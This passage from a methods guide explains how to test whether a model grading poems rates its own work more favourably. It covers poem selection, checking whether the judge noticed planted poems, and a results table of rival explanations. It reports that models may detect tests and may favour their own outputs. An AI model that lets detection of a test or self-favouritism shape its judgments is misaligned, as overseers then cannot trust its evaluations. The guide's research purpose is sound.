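In the poem test, the tester should choose the poems before anyone sees a mark, for example by using the first poem the model writes for each brief. If she has to select poems by their marks, she should discard those marks and collect new ones in every context. She should also leave out the conversation that gave her the idea. People tend to notice and retell a case like the daughter's because the gap was large, so it will exaggerate the usual gap.

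### When the model notices the test

The tester put the other model's poems in the assistant turn, and the judge may notice this. If the judge gives such a poem a lower score because it looks planted, the other model's poems gain less from their position. Part of the 0.5 in the worked example would then be a penalty for the other model's poems rather than a bonus for the judge's own.

Khullar and colleagues acknowledge that models in some of their settings may have detected that they weren't rating their own actions. In the computer-use tests, some models refused to accept that they had taken a harmful action, and the researchers left those cases out of their comparison. This is understandable, since those models hadn't really answered the question, but it also removes the cases in which the set-up failed most visibly, so the remaining results may look tidier than the full set would.

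After collecting the marks, the tester can copy each conversation and ask the model in the copy whether anybody else wrote any of its side. She must use a copy because asking before the mark would reveal the test. She can then calculate the extra once with all the pairs and once without those where the model recognised the planted poem. If the extra is much smaller the second time, detection explains part of it. If it stays the same, detection is a less likely explanation, though a model may respond to a poem's strangeness without reporting it.

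It also helps to make the two authors' poems look alike. Either both or neither should have a title, and both should use the same line breaks and punctuation. But the tester shouldn't have a model rewrite the poems in a uniform style, because the judge's poem would then no longer be in the judge's own words.

### Reading the results

The table assumes that the tester kept the brief in every conversation, averaged several runs, and chose the poems before seeing any marks.

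| Result | What it supports | Rival explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| All four averages are about equal, with a narrow interval | Neither position nor authorship has much effect on these poems | The marks are near the top of the scale, or two influences cancel out |
| Both authors' poems gain equally in the assistant turn | Position raises marks, whoever wrote the poem | The follow-up question sounds like a request for approval |
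| The model's own poems gain more than the other model's | Self-attribution bias | The model noticed the planted poems, finds its own wording more predictable in its own turn, or wrote worse poems that had more to gain |
| The model's own poems score higher by the same amount in both positions | Self-preference | Its poems are better |
| Intact and damaged poems gain equally | Leniency, which a constant correction can remove | The damage was too slight to reveal a change in slope |
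| Damaged poems gain more than intact ones | Loss of discrimination | The intact poems had no room to rise |
| Editing the praised feature costs more than an equal edit elsewhere | The stated reason names something that affects the mark | The edits weren't really equal, or any outsider would have named the same feature |
| Both edits cost the same | The stated reason has no special support | Another feature made up for the one that the tester removed |
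| Neither edit changes the mark, though readers agree that both did harm | The mark hardly depends on these features, whatever the model says about them | The scale is too coarse to register one weak line |
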